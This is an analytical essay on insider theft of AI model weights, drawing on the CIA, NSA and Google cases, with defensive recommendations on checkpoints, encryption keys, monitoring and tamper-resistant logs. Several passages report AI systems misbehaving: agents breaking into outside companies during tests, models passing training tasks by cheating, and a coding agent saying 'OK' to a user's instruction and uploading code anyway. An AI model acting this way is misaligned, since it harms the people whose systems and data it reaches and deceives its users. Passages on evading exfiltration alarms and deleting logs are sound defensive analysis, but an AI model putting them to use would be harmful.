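A simple calculation shows how quickly small mistakes add up. If each checkpoint had a 1 percent chance of being open to the wrong people, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one was open would be:

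1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The assumption of independence is more realistic when different teams have copied checkpoints to different places and set the permissions by hand. If all hundred are in one store under one rule, a single check covers them all, though a mistake in that rule also exposes them all. Being able to check them all at once is an argument for keeping checkpoints together under one rule, even where the company can't reduce their number.

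The comparison with the CIA is weaker on the value of old copies. The backup Schulte opened was almost seven weeks old, but its age made little difference because a hacking tool works until someone fixes the weakness it exploits, and even a retired tool can show how an agency operates. The Task Force noted that WikiLeaks had published material from Stash while newer and easier-to-use versions of the tools existed elsewhere on DevLAN, but it still called the leak the largest data loss in the CIA's history.

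An early checkpoint is worth much less than the finished model. One from the first day of a two-month run is nearly useless because the model has learned very little by then. Later checkpoints are worth more, so a thief would want one of the last few. A company with limited time should therefore look first at the final checkpoints and the versions made from them.

Intermediate checkpoints can also be valuable to a thief. A full checkpoint contains what is needed to resume training, so a thief with enough computers and suitable data could finish training the model. If the checkpoint was taken 80 percent of the way through, this would take about a fifth of the original computation. A checkpoint from before post-training may also lack safeguards that the developer added later, which some thieves would see as an advantage.

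### Keeping track and deleting

A company can only protect the copies it knows about, so it needs an inventory that records who is responsible for each checkpoint, where its copies are, which models came from it and when it should be deleted. People forget to update lists like this, as the NSA's lost spreadsheet of privileged users suggests. It is better for the training software to add an entry whenever it saves a checkpoint, and for a separate program to search the company's storage for large files that aren't on the list. The search has a fair chance of finding an unlisted copy, because 2 terabytes in somebody's work folder is easy to notice, but splitting the weights into thousands of small files makes it harder. The inventory would also help a thief, since it shows where every listed copy is.

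A deletion schedule reduces the number of copies. During a run, the software might keep the ten latest checkpoints and one from each earlier day. When the model is finished, the company might keep the final checkpoint and a few others that researchers have requested, each with a date by which someone must renew the request. The schedule must also cover snapshots, hidden versions and off-site backups. If snapshots last 90 days, a checkpoint deleted today may be recoverable for another three months.

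Engineers will resist deleting much data, because storing a checkpoint costs far less than repeating the training that produced it. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a plausible price for cloud storage, keeping one 14-terabyte checkpoint costs about $280 a month. If the company deletes it and then has to repeat a single day of training on 16,000 processors, at an assumed price of $2 per processor per hour, that day costs $768,000, enough to store the checkpoint for more than two centuries. This comparison leaves out the cost of a theft.

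Deletion also makes results harder to reproduce. A researcher checking a finding from last year may need the exact checkpoint behind it, because retraining the model from the same data and code may not give identical weights. One compromise is to keep only the 2 terabytes needed to run the model, which saves six-sevenths of the storage. Others can then repeat the tests, though they can't resume training exactly where it left off. This doesn't improve security, because the files that are kept are the ones a thief wants.

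Investigators may also need old copies. In the CIA case, they narrowed down which backup had reached WikiLeaks partly by comparing the published files with daily backups the agency still had from 2016. A company that deletes its checkpoints should at least keep the records of who opened them.

### Keeping the keys somewhere else

Encryption can deal with old permissions more directly. The software encrypts each checkpoint with its own key before saving it, and a separate service, run by different people from those who run the storage, holds the keys. To load a checkpoint, a job must request the key from the service, which records the request and releases the key only if the job's owner is entitled to it today. Current permissions therefore apply even to a file restored from last year's snapshot, because it is unreadable without the key.

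Public-key encryption could have protected the CIA's backups. It lets a machine hold a key that only locks files, while the key that unlocks them stays elsewhere. Confluence could then have sent a backup every morning without being able to read the stored backups. Restoring Confluence to an earlier state would have brought back the old passwords and the connection to the backup folder, but the files there would have been unreadable. Schulte could still have copied Confluence's pages from the restored machine, though more slowly, so encrypting the backups alone would not have stopped him from taking the pages.

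The encryption that storage providers apply by default often doesn't keep backups and checkpoints within the limits set on live data. It protects the data if someone steals a drive, but the storage system automatically decrypts the file for any account with permission to read it, even if that permission is out of date or too broad.

Giving each checkpoint its own key also makes deletion easier. A company that destroys a checkpoint's key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies it has lost track of. But copies made from the decrypted file, such as a quantized version in a work folder, remain usable.

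However, the company can lose its own work in the same way. If it loses a key by accident, the checkpoint is gone no matter how many replicas exist, so it has to back up the keys and control access to those backups. If the key service is down when a training run fails, the run can't load its latest checkpoint, which could leave thousands of processors idle. To avoid this, engineers may leave keys on the cluster for emergencies, which would undo much of the benefit. A second key service in another location is safer, but it costs more and gives the company another system to protect.

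A model has to be decrypted to be used. While it runs, its weights are normally readable in the machines' memory, and someone with full control of the host may be able to copy them. Preventing this requires special hardware that shields a running program from the host's own administrators.

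## Do staff copy sensitive work to homes and personal devices?

Access rules, deletion dates and encryption keys mostly protect the copies on an organisation's own systems. Harold Martin and Nghia Pho took classified material home and kept it for years where the NSA couldn't see who else might reach it. Their jobs already let them read such material, and neither is known to have needed a workaround like Schulte's use of snapshots.

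### What the two men kept

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Martin admitted taking material marked as government property from secure locations and government computer systems. CyberScoop reported that he smuggled out thousands of pages and kept some in a shed. The public record doesn't show that any of his employers stopped him.

At Martin's sentencing, his lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder who had never betrayed his country. One of them, James Wyda, said Martin had struggled for years with an undiagnosed mental illness, according to NTD's *Ex-NSA Contractor Sentenced to 9 Years for Stolen Documents*. Wyda told a court in 2016 that Martin's habit began as an effort to be better at his job. The charge required only that Martin had knowingly kept material he wasn't allowed to keep, so none of this was a defence.

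Pho said he had taken copies home to work there and was trying to earn a promotion as he neared retirement, according to the Associated Press' *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018). Judge George Russell found the sentence hard to decide because nobody had proved malicious intent, FindLaw reported. But Pho had received training in storing classified material and had signed numerous non-disclosure agreements, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*. Martin had received training too, and both men knew the rule, so more training would probably not have changed much.

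Before Pho's sentencing, Admiral Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, wrote to the judge that a large volume of sophisticated collection tools had been outside secure space, some of it on internet-connected devices. He said this had forced the agency to abandon certain initiatives. Sophos, a security company, described the loss as years of signals collection work. Rogers wrote the letter to influence the sentence, and outsiders can't check the damage he described.

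### The antivirus program on the home computer

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen NSA material from a worker's home computer after antivirus software from the Moscow company Kaspersky Lab detected the files. Press accounts later identified the worker as Pho.

An antivirus program needs access to every file on a computer. It compares the files with signatures, which are patterns typical of known malicious software, and may send a suspicious file to its maker for study. Such a program could not distinguish the NSA's hacking tools from other malicious software. Kaspersky's researchers were also looking for these tools at the time. They attributed the tools to a group they called the Equation Group, which journalists and other researchers had linked to the NSA.

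Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's side. Between September and November 2014, its software detected 37 different Equation files on a computer with an internet address in the Baltimore area. The file paths indicated that the user had plugged in one or more removable drives. The software automatically sent the detected files to Kaspersky, including a compressed archive that contained some of them. The archive also held four Word documents with classification markings and what looked like source code for the malware. An analyst told the chief executive, who ordered the archive deleted, and the company says it kept only the malicious programs.

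According to Kaspersky Lab's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incident*, the computer ran a product for home users that was set to submit new and unknown malware automatically. By this account, nobody had to attack or misuse the program for the files to leave the computer. It uploaded the whole archive, including the documents, because some of the files inside matched its malware signatures.

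Kaspersky doesn't name Pho, and some details of its account differ from the newspaper's, which described a contractor and put the incident in 2015. But Pho developed tools for the NSA, lived near Baltimore and was still taking material home in 2014, so he fits Kaspersky's account fairly well.

Kaspersky also found that on 4 October 2014 the user installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a back door, a hidden means of controlling the computer from outside. The company says he must have switched off the antivirus program to run it. This finding suits Kaspersky because it offers another explanation for any theft, but it doesn't rule out the first.

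The main dispute is whether anyone deliberately used Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets. The New York Times reported in October 2017 that Israeli intelligence officers, who had broken into Kaspersky's network, saw Russian government hackers using the software to look for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Kaspersky replied that it had never written a signature to find classification markings, that a second group reviews every signature, and that competitors regularly analyse its signatures. It did find a 2015 signature containing the word "secret". An analyst had written it to catch spyware that searched for files with that word in their names, and Kaspersky suggested that someone watching the analyst's screen could have misunderstood it.

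Kaspersky says it found no sign that the material left its network. Outsiders can't check this against the archive because the company deleted it. Even if Kaspersky's account is true, secret source code reached a foreign company because an employee had it on a home computer with ordinary consumer software.

### Did either man's copies reach the Shadow Brokers?

The Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019) mentions the suspicion of Martin, which came partly from Kaspersky. Politico reported in January 2019 that the company had alerted the NSA to him because an account linked to him had sent its researchers cryptic Twitter messages shortly before the Shadow Brokers first appeared.

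The group kept publishing until 2017, while Martin was in custody, so someone else must have had the files by then. The files could still have come from his house. Pho is another possible source. He worked in the unit that made the NSA's tools, and if the computer in Kaspersky's account was his, a back door had exposed it two years before the group appeared. No public evidence settles whether the files came from Martin, Pho or someone else.

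### Copying at AI companies

The clearest case from an AI company is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential documents about the chips and software Google uses to train its models. According to his 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He allegedly uploaded more than 500 files over about a year, starting in May 2022. The indictment also states that this method helped him avoid immediate detection. A program that watches for company files leaving the network may not recognise a new PDF made from pasted text.

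While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. When a Google investigator questioned him in December 2023, he said he had saved the files as evidence of his work there. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, has made similar accusations against a former engineer, Xuechen Li. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, it alleged that Li copied confidential files from his company laptop to a personal storage system in July, shortly before resigning to join a competitor, OpenAI. It also alleged that he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide this, and that he later admitted taking files. These are one side's claims in a civil case. A judge temporarily restricted Li's work at OpenAI that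 September, but such an order only preserves the position until a court has heard the evidence.

Neither case involves somebody taking home a flagship model. Researchers have also reportedly kept model weights on their laptops. This is believable, because people who work with openly available models routinely download the weights to laptops. But such reports mean little unless we know which model was involved. A small experimental model might be of no use to a thief, while the theft of an unreleased flagship would be a serious loss.

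Ding's conviction shows that staff at AI companies do copy confidential documents to personal accounts, but there is much less evidence that they copy model weights.

Pho committed a crime by working on NSA tools at his house, but many AI researchers are allowed to take a company laptop home and connect to the cluster from there, so they have less need to make a forbidden copy. However, the laptop itself may hold code and documents.

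### Why people take things

The motives in these cases differed, so a measure that works against one may do nothing about another. Pho wanted to work in the evenings. He might not have needed his own copies if the NSA had given him a secure machine to use at home, though the agency could hardly have done that for top-secret hacking tools. An AI company can do it for most work, so a well-managed laptop with a reliable connection to the cluster is a security measure as well as a convenience.

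It would not have helped with Martin if he was a compulsive hoarder, as his lawyers said. Someone who collects material without needing it may have no buyer or new employer whose messages could give him away. Limiting what Martin could read would have reduced how much he collected, and searches at the exit might have found the material.

Prosecutors said Schulte acted out of revenge. His quarrel with his colleagues was known, and administrators had already tried to revoke his privileges before he copied the backups. In a case like this, a company may have some warning but only a few days to act on it.

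People who copy files for profit have more reason to behave normally. Ding started uploading files about three weeks before the indictment says he was first offered a job, and he didn't resign until December 2023. A check limited to what departing employees downloaded in their last month would have missed most of what he took. It might work better against someone who behaved as xAI says Li did, copying files within days of resigning.

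The threat of prison seems less likely to deter a compulsive hoarder than someone tempted by profit. It also didn't stop Pho, perhaps because he didn't think he was harming anyone.

### What fits on a personal device

Code, documents and small models fit easily on a personal device. Ding's files would have taken up a small part of an ordinary laptop's drive. A model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to four bits per weight, takes up 4 gigabytes, less than many film files.

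Frontier models, the most capable ones, are harder to take home, but the files needed to run the trillion-parameter model described earlier would fit on one portable drive, even without quantization. A full 14-terabyte checkpoint would need four 4-terabyte drives, which would fit in a small bag. Three such checkpoints would take up less space than the 50 terabytes of electronic material attributed to Martin. A home computer couldn't run the model properly, but a thief who got that much data out of the data centre could store it there until someone with better hardware collected it.

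Credentials are the smallest items and may be the most dangerous. A login key is a few kilobytes at most, but if it opens the checkpoint store, a thief who gets it from a researcher's laptop can take the weights even if the researcher never copied them.

Keys also end up in unexpected files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes how the security company Apiiro searched files that developers had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When a developer tells Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to stop asking permission for a certain command, the agent saves that command in a settings file, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 passwords, keys and other secrets in public copies of these files. Most of the affected projects belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations also owned some. Claude Code tries to keep the settings file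 from being published, but this protection doesn't carry over when someone copies the project to another machine.

### Useful programs that send work elsewhere

The closest recent parallel to Pho's antivirus program is xAI's Grok coding agent. A researcher called Cereblab found that it uploaded the entire codebase it was working on to xAI's servers, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The upload included the project's full history, including passwords that developers had deleted long before. If a user told the agent never to upload a file, it answered "OK" and uploaded the code anyway. Turning off the option to share code for improving the model did not stop the uploads. xAI later added a privacy option and promised to delete the code it had kept, but users had to change a separate setting to prevent all uploads.

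As with the archive on the home computer, the program sent a whole bundle when it needed at most part of it, and the user had given it access for a sensible reason. An engineer who asks a coding agent for help is unlikely to see this as copying secret work to another company, and so may not think of a rule against taking work home.

Other companies may handle the material on the way. HD Moore, a researcher at the security firm Dragos, tested this by sending nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026. He put fake secrets in them, such as web addresses and login keys for Amazon's cloud service. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relayed a report by Ars Technica, each secret went into only one request to one provider, so Moore could trace any secret that was used to the request it came from.

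Intruders appeared to have broken into at least three companies that host AI models. They took a couple of hundred of the fake Amazon keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's service, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The thieves almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which the hosts were processing alongside the fake ones. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that someone was copying the data as it entered the provider's systems.

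Some of the exposure required no break-in. Some services pass requests through resellers, and several of these could read and keep customers' requests using ordinary logging. Privacy settings didn't reliably prevent this. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) reports that somebody opened one planted link from China 24 days after Moore sent it, and that several devices opened it after that. Other links were opened later despite a setting called "zero data retention", which is supposed to stop a provider from storing requests. OpenRouter, which directs requests to different providers, responded by removing three of them, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

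The study doesn't show that all AI services leak, and it didn't cover what employees of AI companies type into them. Researchers at a large laboratory can use their employer's own models on its own machines, which is close to what Moore recommends. The risk is probably greater at smaller companies and among contractors who choose a cheap service themselves. They could lose code, documents and keys this way, but not 2 terabytes of weights, which are too large to paste into a chat window.

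A laboratory could use Moore's method on itself by placing a different fake key in each confidential document or code project. If anyone tried to use one, the laboratory would know that a copy had got out and which document or project it came from. But this only works if the person who took the copy, or someone it later reaches, tries the key. If Martin's papers never left his house, shed and car, a fake key among them would have raised no alarm in twenty years.

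## Why do researchers resist security controls?

Martin and Pho knew the rules they were breaking. The CIA's tool developers had fewer controls to get around, because DevLAN had no user activity monitoring or effective limits on removable drives. The CIA Task Force partly blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". Demand for hacking tools was also growing, and the Center for Cyber Intelligence had put building them ahead of protecting its own systems.

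The CIA already had better monitoring on its main office network. The Task Force blamed "resource choices and cultural resistance" for the delay in extending that monitoring to systems like DevLAN. These are separate problems, since a manager can spend the money on something else without objecting to monitoring. The published pages don't show how much each contributed to the delay, and they give no example of a developer refusing to be monitored. Culture is also convenient to blame because no particular person has to answer for it.

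Some people dislike being watched. A program that records commands may take up none of a developer's time and still feel like an accusation. Researchers also object to practical problems, such as an approval that takes two days, a scanner that slows down a job, or a new rule that breaks a tool that worked last week. Better engineering can reduce these problems, but it won't win over someone who objects to the recording itself. Managers who put every complaint down to a bad attitude will miss the accurate ones, but someone who just dislikes a control also has a reason to complain about its performance instead.

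### Why ordinary controls can slow a cluster

The best public account of how security controls hinder research comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for American government agencies. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) covers large shared computers, including those that train AI models, and warns that researchers may value security only as long as it doesn't significantly slow the machine or get in the way of their work.

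A simplified example shows how a small cost on one computer can become a large one on a cluster. Suppose a security scan runs 1 percent of the time and halves a machine's speed while it runs. A single machine loses only 0.5 percent of its work. But in a typical training job the machines exchange results after every step, so each step takes as long as the slowest machine needs. With 1,000 machines scanning at random times, the chance that at least one is scanning at a given moment is:

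1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 percent

If the machines ran the security scan at different times, nearly every step of the job would take twice as long. Researchers are right to complain about this, but engineers can fix the problem without giving up the scan. Running it on all the machines at the same time would slow the job by only about 0.5 percent.

Storage is harder to scan because there is so much of it. The hundred full checkpoints in the earlier example total 1,400 terabytes, and a scanner reading one gigabyte per second would take 16 days to read them. During that time, it would compete with running jobs for access to the files.

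NIST later went through its standard list of security controls and adapted some of them for these machines. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the public draft of that work, suggest substitutes where the usual control causes trouble:

| Usual control | Trouble on a cluster | Suggested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Log out idle users | The user may be waiting for a job, and logging out can kill it | Use software that keeps the job running after the user disconnects |
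| Make users prove their identity again | This interrupts long downloads and debugging sessions | Require strong proof at entry, and lock the screens of idle computers |
| Encrypt traffic inside the cluster | This may not yet be practical | Use a private network that outsiders can't reach |
| Scan shared storage for malicious software | Scans take too long, and several machines may scan the same files | Scan files on users' own computers before they reach the cluster |
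| Allow only listed software | Researchers keep writing new programs | Run their programs without special rights and keep projects apart |

Guo and colleagues adapted or commented on 60 of the draft's 288 controls and left the other 228, almost four-fifths, unchanged. The final version, which NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026) announced in May, also adapts 60. So the argument that research computers are different works against particular controls, but not against security in general. Removing a former administrator's key from a server, for instance, doesn't slow down anyone's training run.

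Staff who run such machines at national laboratories and universities helped write this guidance. They know the burden the controls impose and would have to live with them. Guo's (2024) slides, *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, which draw on the group's minutes, listed accounting for all the software on a cluster as "impossible". A year later the draft made the narrower claim that such a list may be impractical where users write their own programs. An operator who calls a control impossible may mean only part of the machine, so it is worth asking which part.

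Some of the advice also suits a scientific laboratory better than an AI company. To keep the volume of logs manageable, the draft gives storage and computing machines a lower logging priority than the machines administrators use. An AI cluster keeps its checkpoints in storage, so a company that followed this advice unchanged could have its least detailed logs on the machines that hold its model weights. Guo and colleagues do let operators adapt the guidance, and they warn against logging less of what administrators do.

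### What AI companies say it has cost them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking skills. OpenAI then barred its most advanced models from any research-cluster job that could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the stricter standards that followed took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

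The company estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it checks, though the share varies a lot between tasks. The estimate doesn't measure how much longer research takes. This monitoring is also meant to catch models that misbehave, and recording what employees do with files should need far less computing power.

Few AI researchers have publicly described how security controls affect their work. Forkast, a trade publication, paraphrased Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that the company was consciously slowing research to improve security. No one seems to have published measurements of how fast a team worked before and after a particular control was introduced. OpenAI's account is good evidence that controls can cause serious delay, but it doesn't show which controls were worth the delay.

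Evidence about the benefits is thin too. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) write that there is limited empirical evidence for many of the usual methods of managing insider risk. They also argue that high trust benefits an organisation beyond improving its security. If that is right, a control that makes honest staff feel like suspects harms the organisation in ways that counting processor hours won't measure.

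Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes staff overriding warnings, though these concerned the quality of training, not theft. Automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may have been careless, or the monitors may have raised so many false alarms that the real ones were easy to miss. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise, which addresses both possibilities.

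None of this shows that AI researchers resist monitoring as the Task Force said CIA staff did. By the test used here, AI laboratories clearly have the burdens that can cause resistance, but the evidence of actual resistance is weak.

### The case for and against compartmentation

The Task Force recommended separating "knowledge, tools, and people" more strictly for the CIA's hacking tools, so that each person would see only what their work required. A developer who could open only his own project would have had much less to give to WikiLeaks, though an administrator with access to the backups might have bypassed the limits.

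Compartmentation works differently for weights than for hacking tools. A tool archive contains many separate items, and a thief can use some without the rest. A flagship model's weights are effectively one item, so anyone who can copy them can take the whole model. Compartmentation mainly reduces the number of people who can do that. If 40 of a company's 2,000 employees can read the final weights, a spy has to be one of the 40, recruit one or steal one's login. Code and documents are more like the CIA's tools. At trial, Ding's lawyer argued that Google had left its documents open to thousands of employees and chosen "openness over security", according to The Hacker News.

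Researchers can't always predict what they will need. Guo and colleagues noted in 2024 that an experiment's results may mean a team needs more data than it expected, so access rules may have to change as the work goes on. If each change takes a week to approve, five changes delay a project by up to five weeks.

Security controls particularly hamper safety work, because people looking for a fault often don't know where it is. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. The habit had spread from other training tasks whose instructions did mention a reviewer. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned the habit, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks. Somebody had to read the model's output, compare it with a different set of tasks and get an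 older checkpoint restored. Requiring separate approval for each step would have slowed this down, and someone who could see only the output might have thought the notes were harmless.

The Task Force had found a similar problem among the offices that dealt with CIA staff. The medical service, human resources, security, counterintelligence and line managers sometimes failed to combine what they each knew about a possible insider threat. These gaps were probably not deliberate compartments, but like compartments, they kept anyone from seeing all the warning signs. The same report recommends dividing up knowledge of the hacking tools. I don't see a contradiction, because a security officer can know about an employee's grievance without having access to any of the tools.

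Compartmentation can also make it harder to report a concern. An employee who sees only one part of a project may not know whether the project is dangerous, and may not be allowed to ask the colleague who would know. Strict secrecy rules can make reporting a concern look like a breach, and a manager with something to hide can use those rules to keep others from seeing it. A company can reduce this risk by naming people outside each project whom any employee may tell about anything. It also has to give those people enough access to check what they are told.

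A company can avoid much of the conflict over model weights by letting researchers study a model without letting them copy it. Even researchers who need to read the weights can analyse them on a protected machine and take away only their results. This doesn't help much with algorithmic insights, because someone who has read an idea can remember it.

### An approved system that people want to use

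Staff who find the official system too slow may build their own, as CIA offices did. A good managed environment gives them less reason to do so. A researcher might log in once, find the right software already installed, start a job that keeps running after they close their laptop, and move data over a fast approved connection instead of looking for a portable drive. Someone else would repair the servers, which DevLAN's developers had to do themselves.

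Guo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that programs built with a cluster's own managed libraries often run faster than programs in containers, which bundle their own supporting software. They advise operators to test how much each security tool slows the system, match the controls to each type of machine, and include security in the original design, because tools added later tend to slow it more.

OpenAI's experience suggests that adding security controls late is disruptive. After the Hugging Face incident, it restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then worked through the remaining jobs one at a time. By 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to the new environment. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which left other researchers waiting longer.

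GovCIO Media's *AWS Summit* reports Guo as saying that efficient encryption and dividing a system into zones can improve security without affecting performance. This is more optimistic than his own group's guidance that security measures often slow these machines, though some controls may slow them while others don't. A managed system is easier to use only if the company pays enough people to run it. If adding one software library takes three weeks, researchers will soon go back to running their own unmanaged servers.

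### Does competition always defeat security?

Events in 2026 contradict at least the strongest form of the common argument that no AI company will accept these burdens while its rivals press ahead.

On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, meaning the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed its largest planned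 reinforcement learning run until 28 August and some smaller experimental runs for longer.

Leaving 16,000 processors idle for two weeks would cost about $10.8 million at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier. A company can usually find other work for them, so the delay probably matters more than the money.

Anthropic began its effort in early April. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training to work on safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its engineers the 150 were. Among other things, the effort reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

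Both companies acted because something had alarmed them. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident and its test results for Astra. Anthropic's April effort was a response to Mythos, which its security team thought capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and to the company's growing use of agents. No one had yet discovered the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models got into real computer systems during tests. The CIA acted after its tools had appeared on WikiLeaks, even though, according to the Task Force, breaches at other agencies had already shown which safeguards it needed. Neither AI company had reported a theft of its weights, so both acted at an earlier stage than the CIA did.

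Anthropic admits that its April effort still missed tests run by outside companies, where the July incidents happened. A letter from Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to the letter, this suggests that Anthropic might never have found the incidents by itself. It also means that Anthropic checked its own systems within days of a rival's disclosure, much faster than the CIA did.

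The companies themselves are the source for most of this account. A pause of a few weeks is also easier to accept than a control that slows every project for years. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. It would have less reason to ask if slowing down alone didn't put it at a disadvantage, so competition probably limits how long a company will hold back.

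Removing competition wouldn't solve the problem either. The CIA had no commercial rival trying to release a better hacking tool first, and it still put off securing DevLAN because it had urgent work to do.

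## Would an AI laboratory notice a theft?

The CIA put off securing DevLAN and also had no good way of noticing a theft there. It learned of Schulte's theft only about ten and a half months later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the data. The CIA Task Force wrote that if he had stolen the data for a hostile state, which would not have published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The CIA did notice some of what Schulte did. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the CIA caught him restoring his own administrator rights in April 2016 and gave him a warning. After WikiLeaks published the stolen material, the FBI interviewed him several times and searched his New York apartment within the month. But by then he had had most of a year to get rid of evidence. At his sentencing, Judge Furman said that "we will likely never know the full extent of the damage", as Fortune (2024) reported.

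### How the logs disappeared

DevLAN had no user activity monitoring, so no person or program was checking for odd behaviour as it happened. The odd behaviour on 20 April included an administrator session left open for five days and the sudden use of a seven-week-old backup. The Task Force thought monitoring and better server logs could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it.

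The server kept some logs, but in a folder that its own administrators could empty. According to Leedom's account in Southern District Reporters' *Schulte Trial Transcript* (2020), Schulte listed the files in the folder at 5:55 p.m. and then removed them by name with the ordinary delete command, except for one whose name he mistyped. Two minutes later the folder was little more than half its former size.

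The deleted files held "almost all of the auditing information" for the server, including logins and changes to its virtual machines. Luckily for investigators, the program for managing the virtual machines also kept a record on Schulte's workstation. A more careful thief would have wiped that record too. The contents of the missing files were still disputed at the second trial where, according to Southern District Reporters, Schulte said that such logs did not record some of the data Leedom claimed they did.

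### What looks unusual on a cluster?

Few people had reason to open an old Confluence backup, so a simple alarm on that folder might have worked. But on a research cluster, jobs and agents open checkpoints all day, for example when a training run restarts after a failure, a researcher begins a new variant, or an agent runs a test.

Suppose 50 jobs a day load the trillion-parameter model described earlier. Its weights take up 2 terabytes, so the jobs read 100 terabytes a day in total. A thief who copies the weights once adds 2 percent to that day's total, which is probably less than the difference in reads between a weekday and a Sunday.

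The amount of data leaving the cluster is more informative, because researchers mostly take out results, charts and code. If that normally comes to 200 gigabytes a day, a 2-terabyte copy of the weights in one evening is ten times the usual daily total. These figures are illustrative, since AI companies don't publish real ones, but such a copy should stand out wherever people use weights inside a protected area and take only results out.

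*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends combining the two kinds of evidence. Monitoring software would look for unusually large downloads from a company's model storage, then check whether the same user soon sends a similar amount of data outside the company. Either event may have an innocent explanation, but the two together should be investigated.

A patient thief could send out 10 gigabytes a day, which is 5 percent of normal traffic in this example. Stealing the full weights would take 200 days, and stealing a version quantized to half a terabyte would take 50. An alarm that compares each day with the day before would not detect this. The company would have to add up each person's transfers over months, or set an egress limit, which restricts a thief even if no one notices the theft.

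Monitoring the company's network traffic isn't enough either. A developer could carry weights out on a portable drive, or use valid credentials to send them to outside cloud storage. If the company stores its checkpoints with a cloud provider, a copy to someone else's account may never pass through the company's own network, and only the provider's logs would record it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states, would put all machines that need direct access to the weights in a small inner zone, leaving fewer exits to watch. It would also increase the monitoring of staff with their level of access, from periodic checks at the lowest level to intensive monitoring at the highest. The draft has no chapter on audit logs, because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and relies on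 existing standards for most others.

### What the record should contain

After an alarm, investigators need to know who read which file, where the data went and how much of it there was. Leedom had only some of this for the Confluence backup:

| Part of the record | Example from a cluster | What Leedom had for 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A test job started by an agent working for a named researcher | An administrator session on the host, opened from Schulte's workstation |
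| Object | The final checkpoint of a particular model | The backup of 3 March |
| Destination | A particular machine inside the cluster | No record |
| Amount | 2 terabytes | No record, though he concluded that Schulte had copied the files |

The identity has to lead to a person, which is impossible if several people share the account. For an agent, the record should also name whoever gave it the task. The destination is the most useful column for telling theft from work, because a job that loads 2 terabytes into the cluster's own processors looks the same as a theft in every other column.

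None of this helps if the thief can delete the logs, so the machine should send each entry to a separate server as soon as it is made. That server should accept new entries but allow no changes to existing ones, and a different team should run it. An administrator on the original machine could still stop sending entries, which should set off an alarm, but couldn't delete or alter those already sent. The DevLAN server updated its logs constantly, so a monitoring program on another machine would have had an obvious gap to detect on 20 April.

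The log server's own administrators might still alter entries. One protection is to calculate a short digital fingerprint of the log after every entry and store copies on several other systems. If someone later changes an entry, the log will no longer match the stored fingerprints.

This protects entries from later changes, but someone who fully controls a machine can still make it send a false record of an innocent test while it copies the weights. The storage system and the network exit should keep their own records, so that a thief would have to control those as well to hide the theft.

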